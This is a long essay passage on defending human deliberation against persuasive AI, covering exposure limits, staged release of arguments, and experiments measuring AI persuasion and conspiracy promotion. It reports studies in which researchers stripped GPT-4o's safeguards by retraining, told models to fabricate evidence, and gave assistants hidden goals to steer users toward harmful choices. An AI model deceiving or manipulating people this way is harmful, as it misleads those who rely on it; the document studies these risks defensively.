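A rule that stops Ruth from permanently silencing her adviser would help her even if she lost every argument with the persuader. Some writers on AI persuasion want more rules of this kind. People would have fewer and slower exchanges with persuasive AI, with less depending on each one, rather than trying to win them all.

Limiting exposure is attractive because a persuader can try repeatedly. A persuader with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If it gets only five, its overall chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent, even if the defense doesn't improve. But unless somebody can tell the persuader from honest speakers, the limit has to cover everyone, so Ruth also hears far fewer good arguments.

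### Decoupling deliberation from competition

Christiano developed the idea behind this approach in 2021. He contrasts deliberation, which includes thinking about what one wants, learning from other people and settling disagreements, with competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes people's values. People who have to win tend to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideology spreads best, while people with room to deliberate can wait to delegate decisions until they trust an AI's judgment more than their own.

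One remedy would be for everyone to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano doesn't dismiss this, but he thinks it would be demanding, because people would have to halt war and any economic development that could later give one side an advantage. He would rather let the competition continue and keep it from affecting the deliberation, an approach he calls decoupling.

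Suppose Ruth's neighbor Daniel thinks people should leave wild nature alone, and both of them want a say in what happens to it. Without AI, they would have to raise money and campaign themselves. They could put off the hard thinking until the contest was over, but by then twenty years of campaigning would have changed them both.

If Ruth and Daniel have AI systems that reliably do what they want, each can have a system compete for them by earning money, gathering influence and keeping its owner safe, while they read, think and talk at their own pace. Once Ruth has a clearer view about wild animals, she can tell her system how to use its influence. If both systems shield their owners from the contest well enough, the owners' conclusions won't depend on who was winning.

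The plan fails if the AI systems that compete best have goals of their own. Ruth would then have to choose between losing to Daniel and giving power to a system that will eventually compete with her.

Christiano imagines people living fairly familiar lives under this arrangement, refining their norms and raising new generations, even while the economy around them grows explosively. When a reader pressed him on how long they would have, he said he had pictured ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and that even this might not be realistic. That is much shorter than the centuries advocates of the long reflection usually have in mind.

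### Persuasion is part of both

Christiano admits that persuasion often doesn't fit his division. Ruth, for example, needs to talk to Daniel to deliberate. He knows things she doesn't, they have to reach some agreement eventually, and she can judge the case for leaving nature alone better if she hears it from someone who believes it. But every conversation gives Daniel a chance to win by choosing what to tell her or playing on her fears.

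The mere possibility of manipulation does damage too. If Ruth and Daniel each suspect that the other will soon have an AI capable of manipulating them, both have a reason to make themselves smarter faster than they would like, perhaps by relying on a system they don't trust.

Intent alignment means building AI that tries to do what its user wants. Christiano doesn't think it solves this problem. As one reader of his proposal pointed out, an opponent can still directly manipulate what the user wants, as when the persuader got Ruth to silence her own adviser. The reader added that in strange enough situations Ruth may not know what she wants, so her system would have to ask her to think about it, which draws her back into the contest.

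Christiano says he is not sure there is a clean answer and expects the outcome to be messy. He and others have suggested several partial measures.

### Possible limits and their costs

The most drastic measure is for people to split into communities that deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, before they compare conclusions. The communities could still trade with each other. A persuader that won over one community would not automatically reach the others, and if several communities independently came to the same view, that would be some evidence that no single persuader was behind it.

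In the meantime they would learn nothing from each other, and any disagreement at the end would be hard to interpret. Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) proposes a long process of fixing human flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technology. One commenter argues that slight variants of the same process of reflection can end in fierce disagreement, because what people learn early affects how they understand what they learn later. So if Ruth's community and Daniel's came back with opposite views, that would not show that anyone had manipulated either of them.

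People could instead stay in contact but agree not to use certain kinds of influence or race ahead of each other in intelligence. Christiano suggests making such agreements early, before anyone can twist the terms to gain power. These agreements would need a definition of manipulation that both sides accept and a way to catch violations. Dai told Christiano that in a sane civilization "tons of people" would already be studying this problem, and that roughly nobody was. He also thought that solving it might be enough to avoid enormous losses from bad deliberation without solving metaphilosophy, which he expects to take decades.

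Limits on the length, speed or number of AI messages are simpler because nobody has to recognize manipulation to apply them. One list of proposals is for AI companies, whose employees are the first to talk to new models. It would allow less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after an hour, so a session would contain fewer than about 15 messages. Employees would start with only text and move on to images, audio and video later. A weaker model would rephrase what the new model writes, presumably removing some of its charm, and what the employees write, so that the new model learns less about them.

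Under the same proposals, only a few "model whisperers" could talk to a new model. They would work in pairs, with one approving each message before the other saw it. They would also have no power to change the company's code or access permissions, so if the model won one of them over, that person could do little to help it.

The list is based on two assumptions, that persuasion works gradually and that someone persuaded by an AI can't pass the effect on to others. The second assumption is fairly safe for two employees under supervision, but not for Ruth, who talks to her friends.

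Limiting people's exposure to persuasive AI may leave them less prepared when they do encounter it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, quotes a study in which an AI persuaded people less and less as the experiment went on. The researchers suggest that participants may have started to recognize the AI's style, which people with little exposure would have less chance to learn. But the resistance might not last or carry over to a different AI system.

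With a waiting period, Ruth could hear anything and change her mind at once, but her new view could not affect a binding decision until a fixed time, such as a year, had passed. This is much milder than a quarantine that keeps suspect ideas from her altogether. It also does little harm to honest speakers, because a good argument for intervening in nature will usually still be good a year later. Persuasion that relies on fear or fatigue may lose its effect once she has had a year to reconsider. But the wait won't help if Ruth would never find the flaw in the argument, or if the persuader can keep talking to her all year. It could also be disastrous in an emergency.

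Christiano's restrictions on binding commitments would go further by ruling out some commitments however long Ruth waited. He suggests making the restrictions temporary and relaxing them once people have shown a reasonably high level of competence. But some binding commitments protect deliberation. If Ruth and Daniel promise never to manipulate each other, for example, they will want the promise to be binding. Someone therefore has to decide which commitments to allow.

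### A staged release to 1 percent

New ideas could also reach a small group first. Suppose an AI system in a society of 10 million people has written a new argument for remaking wild ecosystems. Under the rules, 100,000 people chosen at random may read it now, and everyone else has to wait a year. Officials then compare the readers with the rest of the population and decide whether to release the argument.

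The officials would easily catch a harm that was both quick and common. Suppose one person in 10,000 cuts off all their friends in an ordinary year, and the rate rises to one in 1,000 among readers of the argument. The officials would see about 100 cases in the test group where they expected 10. Stopping the release would prevent roughly 8,900 further cases.

They would probably miss a rare harm. If the argument drives one reader in a million to violence, there is about a 90 percent chance of seeing no cases during the year. Full release would still lead to about ten cases in the whole population. Whether that matters depends on how much damage one person can do.

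Delayed effects are a bigger problem for moral ideas. Suppose the argument slowly convinces people, over three years, that anyone who disagrees with it should lose the vote. After one year the readers seem fine, and the officials release the argument. Two years later, when the first readers start to oppose their neighbors' right to vote, everyone else has had the argument for two years. The test still gives a year's warning before the rest of the population is affected. In general, a wait of *w* years reveals effects that appear within *w* years and gives *w* years' warning of slower ones, though the warning is useful only if people can still change their minds.

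A longer wait would catch more, and a civilization with no urgent deadline could accept one. In discussing when to settle space, Christiano guessed that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, a century of delay would lose one ten-millionth. But if the argument for helping wild animals is right, the delay also harms the animals.

The test would also miss effects that depend on how many people believe the argument. If a reader had 50 friends drawn at random from the population, an average of 0.5 of them would also have read it. Almost everyone she knew could question the argument without having read it first. After full release, she might find nobody who could. The officials would learn more about social pressure if they gave the argument to a whole town, but people outside the town still wouldn't have read it.

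The officials also have to know what to look for. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before the launch specifically tracked sycophancy. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' impressions.

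A year-long trial might have done no better if it had measured only whether users liked the model. In Ruth's case too, the readers may say after a year that they understand the argument, agree with it and are glad they read it, even if it has thoroughly misled them.

Finally, the 1 percent have to keep the argument to themselves. If they can discuss it freely, everyone will have heard it within weeks, and if they can't, the officials have cut them off from the people most likely to spot a mistake. A written argument at least stays the same throughout the year, whereas an AI system on trial might behave well only until its general release.

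### Losing the discipline of competition

Dai's main objection to decoupling is that competition may keep people's reasoning sound. Christiano partly agrees. He imagines a person who never thinks seriously about how to use her resources, a community whose bad reasoning habits lead it to insane conclusions, and a careless person who eventually builds a misaligned AI. Normally, all of them would lose influence to more careful people. Under perfect decoupling they would keep it, and everyone else could only wait for them to become more sensible.

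He replies that competition is not a reliable safeguard, and certainly not the best one. A careful deliberator could get much of its benefit by asking where her choices would make her lose in open competition, then thinking hard about whether she still endorses them. Ruth might notice that a society with her views would bankrupt itself looking after foxes. She could then check her reasoning without assuming that her views had been refuted. Societies could also keep the safer kinds of competition, such as competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars.

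Christiano sees his disagreement with Dai as one of degree. On the hopeful view, a few people go wrong and competition removes them. On the gloomy view, nearly everyone goes wrong, and people have made progress only because competition kept selecting the exceptions. If the gloomy view is right, people might have to keep splitting into competing groups, which would defeat the purpose of decoupling.

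The economist Robin Hanson argues for the gloomy view in more detail in *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that cultures stay functional only if there are many different ones and the bad ones die out. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the weaker ones. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, and cultures rarely die. Hanson thinks splitting the world into many small, insular groups would help, but it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation.

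Separate deliberation would provide the variety Hanson wants, but not the selection. If AI systems protected every community from failure, the badly run ones would survive along with the rest. However, this selection favors cultures that last and spread, and a culture can do both while holding terrible moral views. Slave-owning societies, for example, lasted for thousands of years. So ending this selection would seriously harm practical competence, but it's less clear that it would make moral views worse.

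### Meeting again after a separation

Communities that deliberate separately still have to combine their conclusions, and by then they may not trust each other. One commenter on Christiano's proposal asked how two people could each know that the other, or the other's AI, was deliberating in good faith. If persuasion became powerful enough, small groups whose members trusted each other could still deliberate together, but no outsider would dare listen to their conclusions.

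Christiano had raised a similar problem. While the two sides are apart, either may decide to treat the other as an enemy, which would make honest negotiation very hard. He suggests that they could share details of their histories, so that each can see how the other came to its views, or join new communities of people whose backgrounds everyone trusts. He calls these approaches exotic. But if a persuader had misled Daniel's community, sharing its history would expose Ruth to the arguments that misled it.

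### Enforcing the limits

Someone has to count the messages, choose the 1 percent and decide when a year's wait is over, and they could delay arguments against their own rule while letting through arguments that flatter them. Limits that apply to everyone and don't depend on content, such as a fixed number of AI messages per hour, would be harder to abuse than a power to decide case by case. But even a neutral limit favors views that are already popular, because people can keep believing what their parents taught them without further persuasion, while someone with a new idea has to reach people to convince them.

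Christiano expects the politics to be difficult for another reason. Limits on persuasion would hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising and people whose positions sound best in a shouting match. They would have a reason to use these advantages to prevent the limits while they still could.

Even with good limits, slow deliberation can leave one side far more powerful than the other. While Ruth and Daniel talk, their AI systems compete at full speed, and one of them may become vastly richer before they agree. Both would have preferred to promise each other respect before knowing who would win, but they can't do that once they have seen the result. Christiano suggests that they quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid learning the result until they have worked out a better agreement. Alternatively, they could later divide the resources according to a careful prediction of what they would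 have agreed to before knowing who won. He says he has no real answer, though the problem worries him less than persuasion does.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argues that establishing the political order needed to secure a long reflection would require irreversible decisions before the reflection could begin. The same objection applies to limiting exposure to persuasion.

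### Hanson's criticism of the long reflection

Hanson develops this criticism in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), also on Overcoming Bias. He observes that irreversible change is normal. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous effort. To prevent this for centuries, a government would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto that decision, and the reflection might go on forever.

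The essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress, so the discussion might get worse the longer it went on.

In a comment on Dai's essay, Ord called Hanson's criticism a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions, so the two positions are closer than the title of his post suggests.

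Ord's answer makes a stronger case for rules about what people can do with a new belief than for rules about what they may hear. Launching a starship or changing a constitution is rare and visible, so a government could impose a waiting period on it without watching everyone. Persuasion happens in millions of private conversations, much more like the small, scattered choices that Hanson describes. A government that tried to limit all of them would need the intrusive control he warns about.

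Ord is also wary of formal rules for the reflection itself. He thinks humanity made great moral progress over three thousand years without any, and that formalizing the process could make it easier to get stuck. He expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less confident because he thinks people's flaws make it impossible to keep the early stages from going wrong. Even if Ord is right, a one-year trial would not reveal a trap that takes generations to develop.

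## How persuasive AI systems are today

How strict any limits on persuasion should be depends partly on how persuasive AI already is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They registered their plans before collecting data and recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

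### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner whose task was to win their support, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers counted only the change beyond what they saw in this group.

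The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. One group was the best 87 of 1,154 competitors in a four-round persuasion tournament. Another was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

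The AI systems moved participants by about 13 points and beat every group.

| Human persuaders | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

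In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Because nobody could give more than £1, the result is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

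### Speed and length

The human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers tried improving the humans' performance and slowing down the AI.

Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, and the AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it counts only AI conversations from the same experiment. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which is small enough to be chance.

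For the slower AI, the researchers set a target of 51 words every 92 seconds. AI models follow word limits only loosely, so each day the researchers adjusted the limit to correct for earlier messages. If E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected, the next target length is

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words a third of the way through and the debaters' average was 51, its next target would be 46.5 words. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

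The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far people's views moved. This is strong evidence that the AI is more persuasive because it says more, but the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, so it's unclear which of these matters.

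More claims might persuade people because each one adds a reason, or because a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. Both explanations are compatible with rational persuasion. But people might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which is closer to manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. They did find that false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

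### What a slower AI would mean for defense

This result somewhat supports limits on speed and length, like those proposed for AI company employees. But in the experiment the limit removed only about 4 of the AI's 14 points, and the slower AI was still as persuasive as elite debaters after coaching. A persuader that knew about the limit could also practice writing short messages or ask for more conversations.

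The limit would also slow down honest AI speakers. The experiment can't show whether they would lose more or less than dishonest ones, because the researchers gave every AI persuader in the attitude experiments the same strategy of providing information.

The number of claims also makes an argument checker more useful. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, Ruth would have about 23 seconds to check each one while also reading and replying. AI can do much of this work. The researchers used an automated system to extract the claims and check them by web search, but the participants had no defensive AI.

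Slowing an AI down may protect people's opinions better than their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. In a second study, giving people a lot of information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. If the number of claims affects behavior less than attitudes, limiting that number may also protect behavior less. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test their slower AI's effect on donations.

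### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

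These figures give some idea of the recovery rate, *r* in the earlier model. If the AI's effect faded steadily over ten months, it shrank by about 17 percent a month, close to the 15 percent in that model's more hopeful version. But the comparison is loose, because the experiment measured average opinion, not the share of people misled, and most of the fading may have happened in the first few weeks. The participants also went back to ordinary life, where they could hear other views, unlike someone who has silenced her adviser.

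Waiting periods should help, since most of the AI's effect would fade before a decision became binding. How well they work also depends on what happens if the person does nothing. Many consumer laws give customers a few days to cancel a purchase, but only about 1 percent of customers who receive written notice of this right use it. Ruth would probably be better protected if her new view lapsed unless she confirmed it after a year than if it took effect unless she objected.

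A persuader could also talk to the same person repeatedly. If a conversation each month added another 12.9 points and 17 percent of the total faded in between, the total would climb toward 74 points. That total is unrealistic, because later conversations would repeat old arguments and many people would get bored or annoyed. But the calculation shows that the long-run effect depends heavily on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

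### Moral views and longer contact

The policy experiments provide little evidence about deeply held values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to Ruth's situation in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, most of them young, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. One chatbot then discussed four of the acts with each person and tried to shift the ratings, while another discussed four others neutrally.

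When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and two weeks later it was 7.0. Participants found both chatbots about equally convincing, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

The study's main weakness is that the chatbot almost always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. It argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random for every act would have been more convincing. A person can also become more lenient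 about one manager without changing her values.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI increased people's intellectual humility, their willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect had not faded after 14 days. If this holds up, AI could also help people deliberate better.

There is little evidence on longer contact. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of conversations in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI over four weeks. It could help researchers find out whether persuasion builds up. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. The paper also includes a month-long experiment with daily AI conversations. Preferring to talk to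 an AI is different from being persuaded by one, but it would give a persuader more time with Ruth.

The assistant a person asks for help may also be a persuader. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical choices about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some had an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them toward a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, they switched to a harmful option in 42 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for people with a neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60 percent of cases, compared with 28 or 36 percent for people with a neutral assistant (the paper reports both figures).

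Giving the manipulative assistant established psychological tactics made little difference, so a defense that only looks for such tactics could miss much of the manipulation. At least three quarters of the people with a manipulative assistant still found it helpful. But they had nothing to lose by following its advice, and many would probably be more careful with their own savings.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment with 576 people, found that talking to an animated AI character led to more environmentally friendly product choices right afterwards than talking to an AI by text. This suggests that text experiments could underestimate AI persuasion, although choosing a product is very different from changing one's moral views.

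### Why strong manipulation may still be unreliable

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of AI risks, concludes that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments. But it finds limited evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in practice or works better than human manipulation. For example, AI produced only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media. The report came out in February, before Hackenburg and colleagues published their results.

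The report gives several possible reasons. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life than in an experiment, and they usually hear competing views. But it also says recent research suggests that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that these experimental results have not carried over to the real world: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon win elections by arguing with voters. It is less reassuring for Ruth, because people who take deliberation seriously look for arguments and give them their full attention.

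An AI that can shift average opinion may still be unable to reliably control a particular person. Even in the policy experiments, about half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to an AI. Human manipulators have a poor record too. The foot-in-the-door technique, which uses a small request to make people more likely to agree to a larger one, explains only about 2 or 3 percent of the variation in compliance. So an AI would probably fail if it needed one particular official to commit a crime, but it could succeed much more easily if it only needed to move a large population a little.

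Resisting pressure can also be easier when someone else resists it too. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the group gave it. When one other person disagreed with the group, this fell to between 5 and 10 percent. An AI adviser might help Ruth just by disagreeing, if she takes its disagreement as seriously as a person's.

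### How quickly persuaders get good models

The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and companies have released more capable ones since. It is uncertain how much more persuasive the newer models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. Training a model on whether it convinced people can add more. Personalization has had mixed results.

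Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it to persuade, without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general ability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

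By April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders. This suggests that a free model could already match some of the AI systems that competed with the debaters, although the index doesn't measure persuasion.

Suppose Ruth's adviser always uses the best closed model. The adviser is then about four months ahead of a persuader using an open-weight model. The closed model's developer could use that time to train detectors against it before anyone could download an equally capable model. But if AI progress levels off during a long reflection, open-weight models will catch up and this lead will disappear.

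Ruth also loses the lead if she is slow to update her adviser. If models improve steadily and she updates every six months, the adviser will be less capable than the persuader's model for the last two months of each period, or a third of the time. With yearly updates, it will be behind for two thirds of the time.

The lead also would not protect Ruth from anyone with access to the best closed model, including the company that built it. And a more capable adviser helps only if capability determines the outcome. If a four-month-old model can give her 37 plausible claims in 14 minutes, her adviser still has to show her, in the time she is willing to spend, which ones matter.

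## Whether true arguments win when AI argues both sides

Ruth's adviser would have an easier job if true arguments persuaded people better than false ones made with equal skill, and the optimistic view depends on this. If false arguments persuade just as well, a defender with the same AI model as the persuader has no built-in advantage. Hearing both sides would then, on average, leave Ruth where she started, unless she learned something by comparing them.

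In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they told the AI that it could invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

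### Effects on belief

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training. In the second, they used the standard model, which still argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where they told it to. In the third, they added an instruction to use only accurate claims, and in the fourth, they tried newer models.

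| AI model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

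In the first two experiments, the differences between the rise and the fall were small enough to be due to chance, so the AI had no detectable advantage in changing the average person's mind when it argued for the truth.

The three newer models in the table changed people's beliefs much more than GPT-4o did, raising or lowering them by about 20 points on average. This is some evidence that upgrading both sides together does not favor the persuader. The newer models' conversations were also about twice as long as GPT-4o's, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

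Large shifts in belief were more common in the defender's favor, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI made many people a little more suspicious, while the honest one got a smaller number to largely abandon the theory. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern. If people act on a belief only when they are nearly sure of it, large shifts matter most. However, the average starting rating in the first experiment was 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

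Participants' ratings favored the misleading AI. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, and gave the honest AI 5.1. They also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and they found the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. One reason may be that people had picked theories they half believed, so the honest AI had to contradict them. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to the listener. Ruth could easily choose a misleading adviser if she judged by how informative and pleasant it seemed.

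### Why uncertain people are easier to mislead

Costello and colleagues studied only people who were unsure, and true arguments may have a greater advantage with other people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each participant then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When an AI adviser disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 71 percent of the time if it was wrong.

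That gap was larger when participants had been more confident in their answers. The researchers estimate that being right helped the AI by about 1 percentage point with people who were 50 percent confident, and by about 17 points with people who were 90 percent confident. Most of the difference came from people who were confident and correct, who were much harder to talk out of their answers. They presumably knew something about the subject that exposed the false argument.

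So the conspiracy experiments probably understate how much truth helps in general, but they may apply quite well to Ruth, who is deliberating because she doesn't know the answer. This fits Dai's argument that morally uncertain people are the most exposed to manipulation.

True answers had an advantage partly because AI advisers sometimes gave up on defending false ones. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and when the researchers told the AI to argue for day 5, it conceded in more than half of the conversations. Across the experiments, AI advisers conceded in 8 percent of conversations where they defended a false answer, and only once in 1,467 where they defended a true one. If an AI never concedes, Ruth has one less clue that its answer is false. GPT-5, the newest model tested, never conceded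 in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions where a false answer was hardest to defend.

Human advisers seemed worse than GPT-5 at defending false answers. They succeeded 33 percent of the time with false answers and 65 percent with true ones, compared with 63 and 78 percent for GPT-5. The experiment was too small to establish that arguing for the truth helps humans more than it helps AI, but if it does, people's experience with human liars may make them overconfident that they can spot an AI's false arguments.

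### Requiring accurate claims

In the third conspiracy experiment, the AI had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This cut its effect to about 4.6 points when it argued for the false side and left it at about 11 when it argued for the true side. The rule is an asymmetric weapon in Scott Alexander's sense, because it barely weakens honest speakers.

Part of the reduction came from the AI changing sides. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the researchers told it to promote the theory, it didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the AI argued for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64 percent of the standard model's effect. A persuader that obeyed the rule but never changed sides would therefore still be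 fairly effective.

Costello and colleagues also compared only the conversations in which the AI would have followed either instruction. In those conversations, the honest side's advantage was 3.1 points, which is barely statistically significant. The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The first version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) described its three experiments as preregistered, but the revised version says the third had no registration of its own and calls that experiment's results exploratory.

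An AI that can't lie can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the misleading AI still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An argument checker that tested each claim separately would have found little wrong with many of these conversations, and it would have passed the figure that misled Ruth about newborn animals. Shulman's proposal to test what listeners come to believe is better suited to this problem.

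GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as if it had a stricter rule built in. Although the researchers allowed it to invent evidence, it argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where they told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and openly refused in 15.6 percent. The people it was supposed to mislead ended up 14 points less convinced of the theory. So a developer can make a capable model that usually won't mislead people in this way, though the other three models show that developers don't always do so.

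These rules protect people only from persuaders whose makers accept them, so they don't protect anyone from an open-weight model that someone has retrained to mislead. Ruth could refuse to talk to any AI without an accuracy rule, but she would need someone trustworthy to certify which systems have one.

### Correcting people afterwards

After the misleading conversations, the researchers corrected what the AI had told people. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions and rebutted each false claim.

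In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. Standard GPT-4o raised their confidence from 49 to 99 with fabricated evidence, and the correction lowered it to 10.

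The correction also worked after conversations with the newer models, even though the correcting AI was always GPT-4o. A defensive AI may therefore be able to reverse the effects of a more capable persuader, which would help Ruth if she is slow to update her adviser. In the fourth experiment, the correction also preserved the effect of honest conversations, so it did not simply push people back toward their earlier views.

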